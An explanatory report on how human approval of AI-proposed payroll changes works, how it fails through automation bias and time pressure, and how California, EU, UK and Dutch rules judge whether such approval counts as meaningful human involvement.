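# Human approval of AI-influenced payroll decisions: what meaningful review requires and how it fails

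## How a pay run works and where AI enters it

Payroll means calculating what an employer owes its workers, paying them, and sending the taxes it withholds to the government. Employers do this in cycles called pay runs, which start with collecting hours and end with reporting taxes. Someone normally approves the run before the money leaves the bank. Sellers of payroll software now offer AI tools that search a draft run for mistakes, propose corrections and sometimes carry out steps of the run. The sellers usually promise that a person stays in charge, by which they mostly mean the old approval step, where someone looks at what the software proposes and clicks a button. Whether this step protects anyone depends on what that person knows and how much time they have.

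### From hours to net pay

A pay run starts with hours from timesheets or time clocks and personnel changes from the human resources (HR) department, such as hires, leavers, raises and new bank accounts. Many problems arise before any calculation begins. In *The State of Global Payroll*, a survey by the trade association PayrollOrg, 40% of respondents named late or incorrect HR data, the most common problem at this stage (Gerbin and van der Klis-Busink, 2026). *Meet Your New Payroll Assistant*, a QuickBooks marketing article from the software company Intuit, traces many payroll problems to how systems share data and people apply rules, rather than to the arithmetic.

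The software then calculates net pay (what reaches the bank account) from gross pay (what the worker has earned). Suppose a worker in the United States earns $25 an hour and, over two weeks, works 80 ordinary hours and 6 hours of overtime at time and a half. Gross pay is $2,000 plus $225, or $2,225. Social Security and Medicare take 7.65% of that, which is $170.21. If income tax takes another $210 and union dues $40, net pay is $1,804.79. The software repeats this for every worker and lists the results in a payroll register. KSGFOA's *Internal Control for Payroll* (2019), a training course for government finance officers in Kansas, lists the usual contents of a register, including the employee's name, gross pay, adjustments and net pay. If someone forgot to enter the six overtime hours, the register would still add up, but the worker would be $225 short before tax.

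A payroll specialist compares the draft with the last run and looks into anything odd. Someone approves the result, and someone releases the payment file to the bank. The employer then sends the withheld taxes and its own share to the tax authorities and reports them on periodic returns. It corrects mistakes found later with an adjustment in the next run or, if the worker cannot wait, with an off-cycle payment, meaning one outside the regular run. Employers also use off-cycle payments to pay departing workers. Topping up an underpayment is fairly easy, but recovering money from a worker who has spent it, or from a thief's account, is much harder, so the check before release is important.

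### Who prepares, who approves, who releases

Payroll departments normally split this work. HR enters the personnel changes, a payroll specialist prepares the run, a payroll or finance manager approves it, and someone with authority over the bank account releases the money. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments, sorts financial duties into custody of money, recording, reconciliation and authorization. In its cash deposit example, one employee takes customers' money to the bank, another keeps the books, a third checks that the whole deposit arrived, and a fourth signs checks and authorizes transfers.

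An employee who can create a worker record, attach a bank account to it, approve the run and release the money can pay a person who does not exist. Under the State of Idaho's guidance on payroll controls, no individual or small group should be able to initiate, approve, undertake and review the same action. Some employers go further and require dual approval, which means two people must each approve an action before it takes effect. Separating these duties also catches honest mistakes, if the second person actually checks the work.

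Small employers often lack the staff for this. The Office of the Washington State Auditor advises them to bring in an independent reviewer, and adds that this reviewer must understand the risks they are there to watch. That condition is easy to forget once approval has become a button. Authorization in the full sense is approval by a person who has the power, information, competence and time to refuse, and who has examined the case. Rubber-stamp approval is a recorded approval that the person would have given whatever the recommendation said. Both can leave the same entry in the log. (Which of them counts in law as human involvement is a separate question.)

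AI tools disturb the old split between preparing and reviewing payroll corrections. When software prepares a correction, the specialist who used to prepare it becomes its reviewer, who examines the recommendation before it takes effect. The employer may then believe that two parties have checked the run when only one person has. Paychex's *Agentic AI in Payroll Operations* (2026), guidance from a large payroll provider, recommends that whoever configures an AI agent should not also approve its output. An agent here is software that carries out several steps of a task without a person starting each one.

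### Flagging, drafting and acting

An AI recommendation is any AI output that proposes a pay action or marks an item as correct or suspect. In its lightest role, the AI only compares the draft with earlier runs or other records and flags what looks wrong. QuickBooks gives the example of an employee who logs far more overtime than usual in a single week. The system puts the flagged items on an exception list for people to review, and the rest go unreviewed. Whoever sets the thresholds for that list therefore decides which items people will review.

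AI can also draft a correction and leave the decision to a person. Workday's *Meet Payroll Agent* (2026), a brochure from a seller of HR and payroll software, illustrates the intended process. In its example, three workers have moved from one company to another, leaving seven unsettled balances totaling $5,091.70 in the old companies' books. The agent finds the balances and prepares a file of 14 payment lines, with a reversal in the old company and a matching payment in the new one for each balance. The user can then submit the changes or share them for review. Workday claims that the agent explains the cause of a problem in under a minute and saves a half-day search, but the brochure gives no measurements to support this. The file in the example also totals $5,091.80, ten cents more than the balances it is meant to settle. This is presumably a typing error, but an approver would be expected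 to notice such a discrepancy in a live pay run.

In September 2026, Workday's manual *Payroll Agent Skills* (2026) listed three skills: analyzing changes in minimum wages, answering basic questions about pay, and finding missing or outdated data, such as when a worker has not chosen how to be paid. It did not list moving balances between companies. ADP (2026), another large payroll provider, announced an agent in April that detects variances in pay data and suggests corrections for staff to review and approve. ADP estimates that the agent saves up to 30 minutes per payroll cycle.

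Other tools carry out steps themselves. According to *Get started with the Payroll AI*, Intuit's assistant texts employees to collect their hours, follows up on discrepancies, saves a draft and runs the payroll once the customer approves. In a small business the customer may be the owner, and the owner's approval is then the only human check between an employee's text message and a payment. Paychex (2025) says that its AI has processed thousands of client payrolls from phone calls and emails with "near 100% accuracy", but it doesn't define accuracy or report the number of mistakes.

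Some of the automation happens before the pay run begins. Paychex also sells a tool that scores each timecard against thresholds, such as missed punches or departures from the schedule, and can approve it automatically. Only the anomalies reach a person, according to HRTech Cube's *Paychex Unveils Cutting-Edge AI and Agentic Workforce Management Solutions*, a repost of the company's announcement. The manager who later approves the pay run may therefore be approving hours that no person has looked at. Paycom's *Reality Check* describes a different arrangement, in which the software automatically starts and builds each run, then guides employees to fix errors before submission. Employees therefore review their own payslips, and they have a stronger reason to notice an underpayment than to report an overpayment.

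### Why a calculation engine and a language model fail differently

Conventional payroll software uses a calculation engine, a program that applies fixed rules (such as tax tables and overtime multipliers) to the inputs. The same inputs give the same result every time, so its mistakes are systematic. If someone enters the time-and-a-half multiplier as 1.4 instead of 1.5, the engine underpays every hour of that overtime by the same proportion. A tester who checks one affected payslip by hand will find the error, and correcting the multiplier stops it across the company. Fixed-rule automation also often breaks when something unexpected happens, according to Paychex.

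A language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, generates text that is likely to follow the text it has received. Unlike a calculation engine, it can process a manager's rambling email about a late timesheet. But it may misread that email and handle a nearly identical one correctly, and its explanation can be equally fluent in both cases. Workday's *Concept* (2026), a page of the company's administrator guide, warns that its payroll agent can occasionally misinterpret questions or present unexpected results. It tells customers to verify the output, including numbers, against the source of truth before acting on it.

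A reviewer who checks one result of a calculation rule learns something about every result of that rule, but ten correct proposals from a language model are much weaker evidence about the eleventh. A product can also combine the two, with a language model interpreting the request and a calculation engine doing the arithmetic. The arithmetic may then be correct even when the model has misinterpreted the request.

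Tools that look for unusual changes from past pay runs will not detect that a worker has been on the wrong pay rate since the day of hire, because the error causes no variance from one run to the next.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's recommendation, or on its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation, such as deleting six hours of real overtime as a duplicate entry. This is an error of commission. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a worker may have been paid at the wrong rate since being hired, but nobody opens the record because it never appears on the exception list.

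More careful review of the AI's proposals will not help that worker. ADP promises that with its agents practitioners can "feel confident that nothing slipped through", but a list of the problems a tool found does not show whether it missed others. AI Magazine (2026) reported that Workday leaves final decisions to humans where errors have financial or legal consequences, and lets other agents monitor and analyze without human oversight. I doubt payroll tasks can be separated that clearly, since an unlawful deduction that a monitoring agent fails to flag also has legal consequences.

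### How often payroll goes wrong, and who uses AI

The most widely quoted error figures come from a 2022 survey by the accounting firm EY, publicized by the payroll software seller Paycom. Paycom's *EY survey* reported that one payroll in five contained errors, that the average organization made 15 corrections per pay period, and that each error cost $291. The respondents were 508 people who work with payroll at US companies with 250 to 10,000 employees. In October 2026, a new EY analysis commissioned by Paycom raised the cost to $339. Tilo (2026) explained in *What are the most common payroll errors in workplaces?* that EY reached the new figures by adjusting the 2022 data for inflation. The new figures therefore do not show whether errors have become rarer since AI tools arrived.

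| Type of error | Errors per 1,000 employees a year | Yearly cost of correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| Time, attendance and expenses | 1,139 | $289,722 |
| Vacation, paid time off and sick time | 721 | $255,252 |
| Benefits | 503 | $162,213 |
| Scheduled earnings and deductions | 410 | $157,540 |
| Tax withholding and allocation | 229 | $157,214 |
| Direct deposit | 159 | $51,948 |

The rows add up to 3,161 errors, or about 122 in each two-week run at a company of 1,000. That is hard to reconcile with 15 corrections per period, or with four in five payrolls being error-free. Respondents may have counted a missed time punch as an error even when someone fixed it before payday. Paychex's *WISE at Work* (2026) gives an average payroll error rate of 1.2% but names no source for it. None of these numbers is reliable enough to use as a base rate for a particular employer.

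Estimates of AI use vary just as widely. In PayrollOrg's survey of 164 respondents, which ran from February to April 2026, 44% used AI in payroll, including 20% who were piloting it and only 5% who used it widely across the whole process. The survey also found that 28% had no control framework for global payroll. ADP's *The Potential of Payroll in 2026* (2026), the company's own survey of 1,816 senior payroll leaders at employers with more than 1,000 staff, put current use at 35% for error detection and 32% for calculations. It also found that 72% were reviewing how to run payroll with fewer people, which affects how many hours will be left for review.

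The highest figure comes from Australia. IDM's *Payroll complexity drives AI Compliance* reports that 77% of 540 decision-makers there said their organizations used AI for payroll compliance, and 42% said their organizations used it to monitor payroll. Yellow Canary, a payroll compliance company, paid for the survey. The survey question included tracking new legislation and reviewing contracts, so the 77% covers much more than AI in the pay run.

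### A worked example

A hypothetical employer that pays 5,000 workers every two weeks illustrates the reviewer's position. The figures are round assumptions, not estimates from the surveys.

| In each pay run | Number |
|---|---|
| Payslips | 5,000 |
| Changes the AI proposes, each to a different payslip | 400 |
| Wrong proposals (2%) | 8 |
| Time for one reviewer | 4 hours, or 36 seconds per change |
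| Payslips without a proposal | 4,600 |
| Wrong payslips among these (0.2%) | about 9 |

A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 392 times out of 400. On average, one proposed change in 50 is wrong, and the reviewer encounters one about every half hour. For long stretches between errors, reading the changes carefully produces the same result as approving them unread.

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong items sent to them that they stop, so stopping 6 of the 8 wrong items gives 75%. The override rate is the share of all recommendations that reviewers change or reject. A reviewer who rejects 8 sound recommendations and passes all 8 wrong ones has an override rate of 2% and a catch rate of zero.

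Even a reviewer who catches every error in the payslips they check leaves about 9 wrong payslips in the run, because nobody examines the other 4,600. Checking all 5,000 in the same four hours would leave just under three seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each proposal, perhaps enough to open the timesheet and check the pay rate, would take more than 33 hours, most of a working week in every two-week cycle.

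## What the law counts as human involvement in a pay decision

Suppose the reviewer in the worked example, who has 36 seconds for each proposed change, also has no access to the timesheets and contracts behind the changes. The applicable law determines whether her approval counts as human involvement and what the consequences are if it doesn't. Under California's privacy regulations and the data protection laws of the European Union and the UK, the special rules for automated decisions don't apply if a human really makes the decision. The EU AI Act, the EU directive on gig work and California's new law on automated firing require human oversight. An employer that underpays a worker is liable under wage law no matter who approved the payslip.

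### California's three conditions

In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), automated decisionmaking technology means technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisionmaking, or substantially replace it. A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a reviewer's work to count as human involvement, she must:

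- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The reviewer must meet all three conditions. Most payroll managers have the authority to refuse a change, at least on paper, so payroll approvals will probably fail on the second condition. If the AI proposes to delete six hours of overtime as a duplicate entry, the timesheet is relevant information, and a reviewer who cannot open it cannot analyze it. The regulations set no minimum review time and do not specify how much of the record she must examine. The case is harder if the same AI summarizes the timesheet for her. The summary is arguably more output from the technology, in which case reading it would not satisfy the condition.

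The rules apply to "significant decisions", which include decisions that provide or deny compensation. The definition lists salary, hourly or per-assignment pay, incentive pay such as a bonus, and other benefits. Deleting six hours of overtime denies a worker hourly pay, so it seems to qualify. An employer could argue that payroll involves no decision because it only calculates what the contract and the law already require. This is plausible when the software multiplies hours by a rate, but much less so when it determines which hours are genuine.

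The definition excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets, provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking. An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), gave an example that the exclusion would not cover, in which a business analyzes its best managers in a spreadsheet and then promotes junior employees who resemble them. The final text drops the example but keeps the condition. A conventional calculation engine may therefore be excluded when it does arithmetic, but lose the exclusion if the employer lets it make a decision that a person would otherwise make. Whether a product is called "AI" makes no difference, and the employment law firm Littler points out that even simple rule-based tools may be covered.

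The regulations protect employees as well as customers, but they apply only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so they do not cover government employers or many non-profits. Businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 1, 2027, including for tools they already use.

An employer whose reviewer fails the test can still let the software decide pay, but it must notify workers beforehand and explain, on request, how the software reached its output about them and what the employer did with it. Normally it must also let workers opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it uses the tool solely to allocate work or compensation, the tool "works for the business's purpose", and the tool does not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations set no maximum error rate for meeting the second condition, so it is unclear whether a tool that gets one proposal in 50 wrong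 would qualify. The employer can also refuse an opt-out if it lets workers appeal to a human reviewer, who must consider whatever they submit.

Both the advance notice and the answer to a worker's request must explain how the employer uses the output to make the decision. The regulations list the role of a person who does not meet the three conditions as an example of what this explanation may include, so it is unclear whether an employer could leave that role out. Workers who received an honest notice about the 36-second reviewer would learn that someone approves the changes without seeing the records behind them.

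### Article 22 and the drivers' cases

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the worker obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees can rarely refuse freely.

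Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities explained in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This is close to the California test. The law firm Manatt notes in its summary, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, that the human involvement carve-out brought California nearer to the GDPR.

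The court decisions closest to payroll concern ride-hailing. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against Uber and its rival Ola for information about how the companies' software treated them. Ola's system automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid. A lower court had found in 2021 that these deductions involved no person and significantly affected drivers. After the appeal, Ola still had to explain the logic behind them. An employer whose software deducts pay without human involvement should expect the same treatment. The Ola ruling is less useful as a guide to corrections that favor the worker or that a person has approved.

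Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. It argued that a specialist team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The lower court accepted this as human involvement, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. Losing an account is far more serious than losing six hours of overtime, so the case is little guide to how much checking a small correction needs. But the reasoning applies directly to dual approval, because two signatures are not evidence of human involvement if the employer cannot show what either person examined.

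A later judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes the employer's position harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a payroll vendor's recommendation could be the decision even though someone at the employer approves it afterwards. The analogy is imperfect because the court worried that a borrower would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of the score from either company, and that problem doesn't arise when an employer runs its own tool.

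A high acceptance rate alone would not prove that a payroll reviewer draws strongly on the recommendations, since most of them are right.

### What the Dutch and British rules add

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention. It asks organizations to consider the technology, the work process and how managers oversee it, as well as the reviewer. Time pressure, lack of knowledge or a badly designed screen can each make a review merely symbolic, and the 36-second approval fits that description fairly well. Training the reviewer would not solve the problem if the employer left the workload and the screen unchanged. The guidance isn't binding law, but it comes from the regulator that would investigate a Dutch employer.

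The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed both the test for decisions based solely on automated processing and the consequences of meeting it. A decision now falls into this category if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When applying the test, organizations must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can do so through regulations. Because the test concerns involvement in taking the decision, a manager's review of a payslip doesn't count if it happens only after the worker complains.

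The old UK rule prohibited most significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new rule generally permits them, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. The employer must tell workers about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British employers therefore have less reason than those in the EU to claim that a person made the decision. An employer can admit that the software sets the correction and focus on handling complaints, but that helps only workers who notice that their pay is wrong.

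### The EU AI Act and the question of whether payroll is high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires a company that develops such a system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help those people remain aware of automation bias, which many experiments have measured.

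Article 26 binds the organizations that use the systems. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work. Neither article requires a person to approve each output or sets a minimum time for approval. "Necessary support" could well include time and access to timesheets, but the Act does not define the term.

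These duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for employment systems. Courts have therefore had no opportunity to rule on whether the duties cover payroll tools.

The argument for treating payroll as high-risk begins with the Act's list of employment uses, which includes AI systems intended to make "decisions affecting terms of work-related relationships". Pay is among the most basic of those terms. The Act's preamble also justifies the category by the effect such systems can have on workers' livelihoods and rights, and missing a week's wages quickly affects a worker's livelihood.

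The case against including payroll in that part of the list is that payroll carries out terms already agreed. The other entries there, such as promotion, termination and performance monitoring, involve judgments about a person, whereas finding a missing bank account number does not. The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Another exemption covers tools that detect deviations from earlier decisions and do not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Software that only executes rules written by people is not AI under the Act.

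These exemptions don't apply to a listed system that profiles people. I expect a tool that moves an unsettled balance between two companies' books to fall outside the high-risk category. A tool that scores each worker's timecards for punctuality is probably inside it if the employer uses the scores to evaluate people. A court could disagree with either classification. A tool that proposes deleting someone's overtime because it departs from their usual pattern is harder to classify, and this is one of the most ordinary uses of AI in payroll. The classification depends on the purpose the developer intended, so the vendor's documentation will matter a lot.

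### Pay on gig-work platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals with pay more explicitly, but it applies only to digital labor platforms. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* defines these as platforms that provide a service at least partly by electronic means and at a customer's request, organize paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated monitoring or decision-making systems. The directive therefore covers a delivery app but not a supermarket that uses an AI payroll tool.

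Under the directive, automated decision-making systems include those that "take or support" decisions about earnings, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve what the software proposes. Workers can ask for an explanation of such a decision. If the platform refuses to pay for work done, it must also give written reasons no later than the day the refusal takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. The people who oversee these systems need the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive protects them from dismissal for doing so, which matters when their managers don't want the pay run delayed.

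The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment". This doesn't cover every pay decision. Withholding a month's earnings might count as equivalent detriment, but a small deduction almost certainly would not.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026, but few did so on time. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted three that had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on a count by EUobserver, adds Lithuania, which makes four by the deadline. It also lists Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia as having met parts of the directive. In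 a country that is late, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

### California's law on automated firing

California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on September 30, 2026, and applies from July 1, 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other supporting information such as personnel files. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision.

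This rule is stricter than the privacy regulations, because a reviewer without records cannot corroborate anything and the employer has to stop. But the duty covers only discipline and termination, not ordinary pay corrections. The statute doesn't define "disciplinary decision". An unpaid suspension would presumably qualify, and a bonus withheld as punishment might too.

Payroll data can also lead to discipline. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI tool that reviews timecards and identifies a worker as chronically absent. If a reviewer finds from the worker's file that the absences were protected leave, the employer cannot use the output to discipline the worker. If the same output also reduced the worker's pay, the duty to corroborate would not apply to that reduction.

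One provision does extend to pay by barring employers from using an automated system to violate labor laws, including wage laws, or to prevent compliance with them. A tool set up to remove earned overtime would clearly break this rule. It is unsettled whether an unintended error by a badly tested tool also counts as "using" it to violate the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

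The narrow scope was a political choice. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that defined employment decisions to include anything that materially affected a worker's compensation. He called its restrictions overly broad and argued that the state should first see how well the privacy regulations worked. The 2026 law leaves those regulations in force, so they remain California's main rules on automated pay decisions.

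### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

If the rules don't apply when a human is involved, employers have an incentive to add a reviewer and change nothing else. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes California's test as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities", provided that the reviewers are trained and actually analyze the output. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog worried in *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* that companies would claim human control when a person was merely signing off hundreds of automated decisions a day; the reviewer in the worked example signs off 400 in four hours.

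Under the final text, regulators can reject a review in which someone only signs off, because that person does not meet the three conditions. Such reviews are hard to detect, though, because the employer judges for itself whether its reviewer meets the conditions. If it concludes that she does, it owes workers no notice about automated decisions, so the workers who could complain about a sham review never learn that software proposed the change.

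The time needed for review creates the same incentive. At five minutes per change, reviewing 400 changes in each of 26 pay runs takes about 870 hours a year. At 36 seconds each, it takes 104. Admitting that the software decides would take even less reviewer time, but the employer would have to write the notice and answer workers' requests. It could usually refuse opt-outs for pay decisions, so giving notice may take much less work than a real review. With a nominal reviewer, the employer can avoid both the real review and the notice, as long as nobody investigates.

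California considered a rule that would have weakened this incentive. A March 2024 draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. Most AI-drafted pay corrections would have met that description even after careful review, so employers would have owed the same notices with or without such review, and would have had less reason to pay for it. Colorado's privacy law takes a middle course. According to Manatt, it also regulates automated processing that a human has reviewed or taken part in, although the law doesn't protect people in their role as employees.

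Employers may also have to prove that the review was real. The GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and Uber lost partly because it could not. SB 947 puts the burden on the employer once someone has shown that it used an automated system for a disciplinary decision. However, The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the statute does not define "primarily relies", which gives employers another threshold to argue about. The approval log could help an investigator in any of these legal systems. For example, an employer would have difficulty showing that a reviewer had done any analysis if the log recorded 400 approvals half a minute apart, with no timesheet opened.

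### The same approval under each rule

The table assumes that the reviewer understands the software and has the power to refuse, and that she lacks only time and access to the source records. Its answers are interpretations of the rules, because none of the judgments above concerned a payroll approval like hers.

| Rule | Does it cover a routine pay correction? | Does her approval count? | Consequence for the employer |
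|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Probably, if the software determines which hours or amounts are valid | No, because she cannot analyze the other relevant information | Notice and explanations from January 1, 2027, but usually no opt-out |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably for a deduction; doubtful for a small correction in the worker's favor | Very unlikely, and the Dutch guidance points the same way | The employer needs one of the three exceptions |
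| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | As under the GDPR | Probably not, but "meaningful" has no detailed definition | The employer may automate the decision, with safeguards |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Probably inadequate as oversight, though the Act sets no standard for time or access | None until December 2, 2027; after that, a breach of Article 26 if the tool is high-risk |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, but only on digital labor platforms | It makes no difference to the worker's right to an explanation and review | Explanations, reviews and written reasons for refusing payment, where national law is in place |
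| California SB 947 | Only if the correction is disciplinary | No, because she cannot corroborate the output | From July 1, 2027, the employer must not use the output if it was the primary basis |

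## How reviewers behave when an AI recommendation is in front of them

The reviewer in the worked example has four hours to check 400 proposed changes, of which 8 are wrong. How many of the 8 she stops depends on how closely she checks recommendations that already look finished. There appears to be no published experiment on payroll approval, so the evidence has to come from experiments that gave people wrong AI suggestions while they were reading tables, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants or approving computer commands. In the two largest of these experiments, people caught 82% of one kind of error and 14% of another. The reasons for that gap are more useful to an employer than an average of the figures, which would mean little.

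### Checking a figure against its source

The task closest to payroll comes from climate reporting. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a suggested figure for a particular year and type of emission, and the participant had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, which contained four wrong suggestions.

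The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. The payroll examples in the last column are rough equivalents and were not part of the experiment.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught | Similar payroll error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped number, such as two confused digits | 82% | A $25 hourly rate entered as $52 |
| Real figure from the wrong year or emission type | About 77% | Last period's hours in this period's run |
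| Figure that breaks the rules on what counts | 31% | Overtime pay that ignores a bonus the law counts toward the overtime rate |

Anyone can find the first two errors by comparing the suggestion with the table, but finding the third requires understanding the reporting rules. Participants learned these rules in a short tutorial and could reread them at the bottom of every screen, but still missed more than two thirds of the violations.

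The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these misses the AI caused. Some of the rule violations may have been too hard to spot for people without training in emissions accounting. Payroll specialists should do better on payroll rules than crowdworkers do on emissions rules.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they marked fewer suggestions as wrong than the other half. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so overall accuracy was almost the same (68% with the extra step and 66% without). Payroll software creates a similar imbalance in effort if approving a change takes one click and rejecting it means working out the right amount.

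### When a wrong recommendation is worse than none

Psychologists began measuring this problem in aviation. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and a colleague had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that announced events requiring a response. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed it 41% of the time (an error of omission), while students with only the gauges missed 3%. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about two thirds of the time (an error of commission).

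Later work found similar effects among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the AI and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Part of this 60-percentage-point gap is probably the benefit of correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

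*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomized trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time in the group that received errors and 90.5% of the time in the other group.

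These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained them, the doctors' first choice was correct in roughly 62% of the cases with bad advice. The doctors were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of them consulted it. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger.

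The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without AI.

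In hiring, people followed the AI even more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 online participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Each participant did the task once without AI and then three times with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favored one racial group.

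Without AI, participants chose a White majority for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. When the AI was less biased, favoring White candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices substantially toward them.

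The four main candidates in this experiment were equally good, so a participant who used the AI's choice as a tiebreaker didn't end up with a worse candidate. The harm appears only across many decisions, when the ties repeatedly go against one group. Payroll has comparable cases, such as a timesheet entry that could be either overtime or a duplicate. If the software always suggests "duplicate" and the reviewer always agrees, each decision looks defensible on its own, but workers lose pay overall.

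People may also treat a number differently because they think an AI produced it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they could revise, and told them that either a person or an AI had assigned it. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they believed the score came from an AI rather than a person. A payroll reviewer might likewise undo less of an unjustified deduction when software proposes it, although grading leaves more room for opinion than pay does.

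### Rare errors and the habit of approving

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a pay run does. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, and half of the recommendations that the misled doctors could consult were wrong too. In the worked example, one proposal in 50 is wrong. The difference matters because people get worse at finding things that rarely appear.

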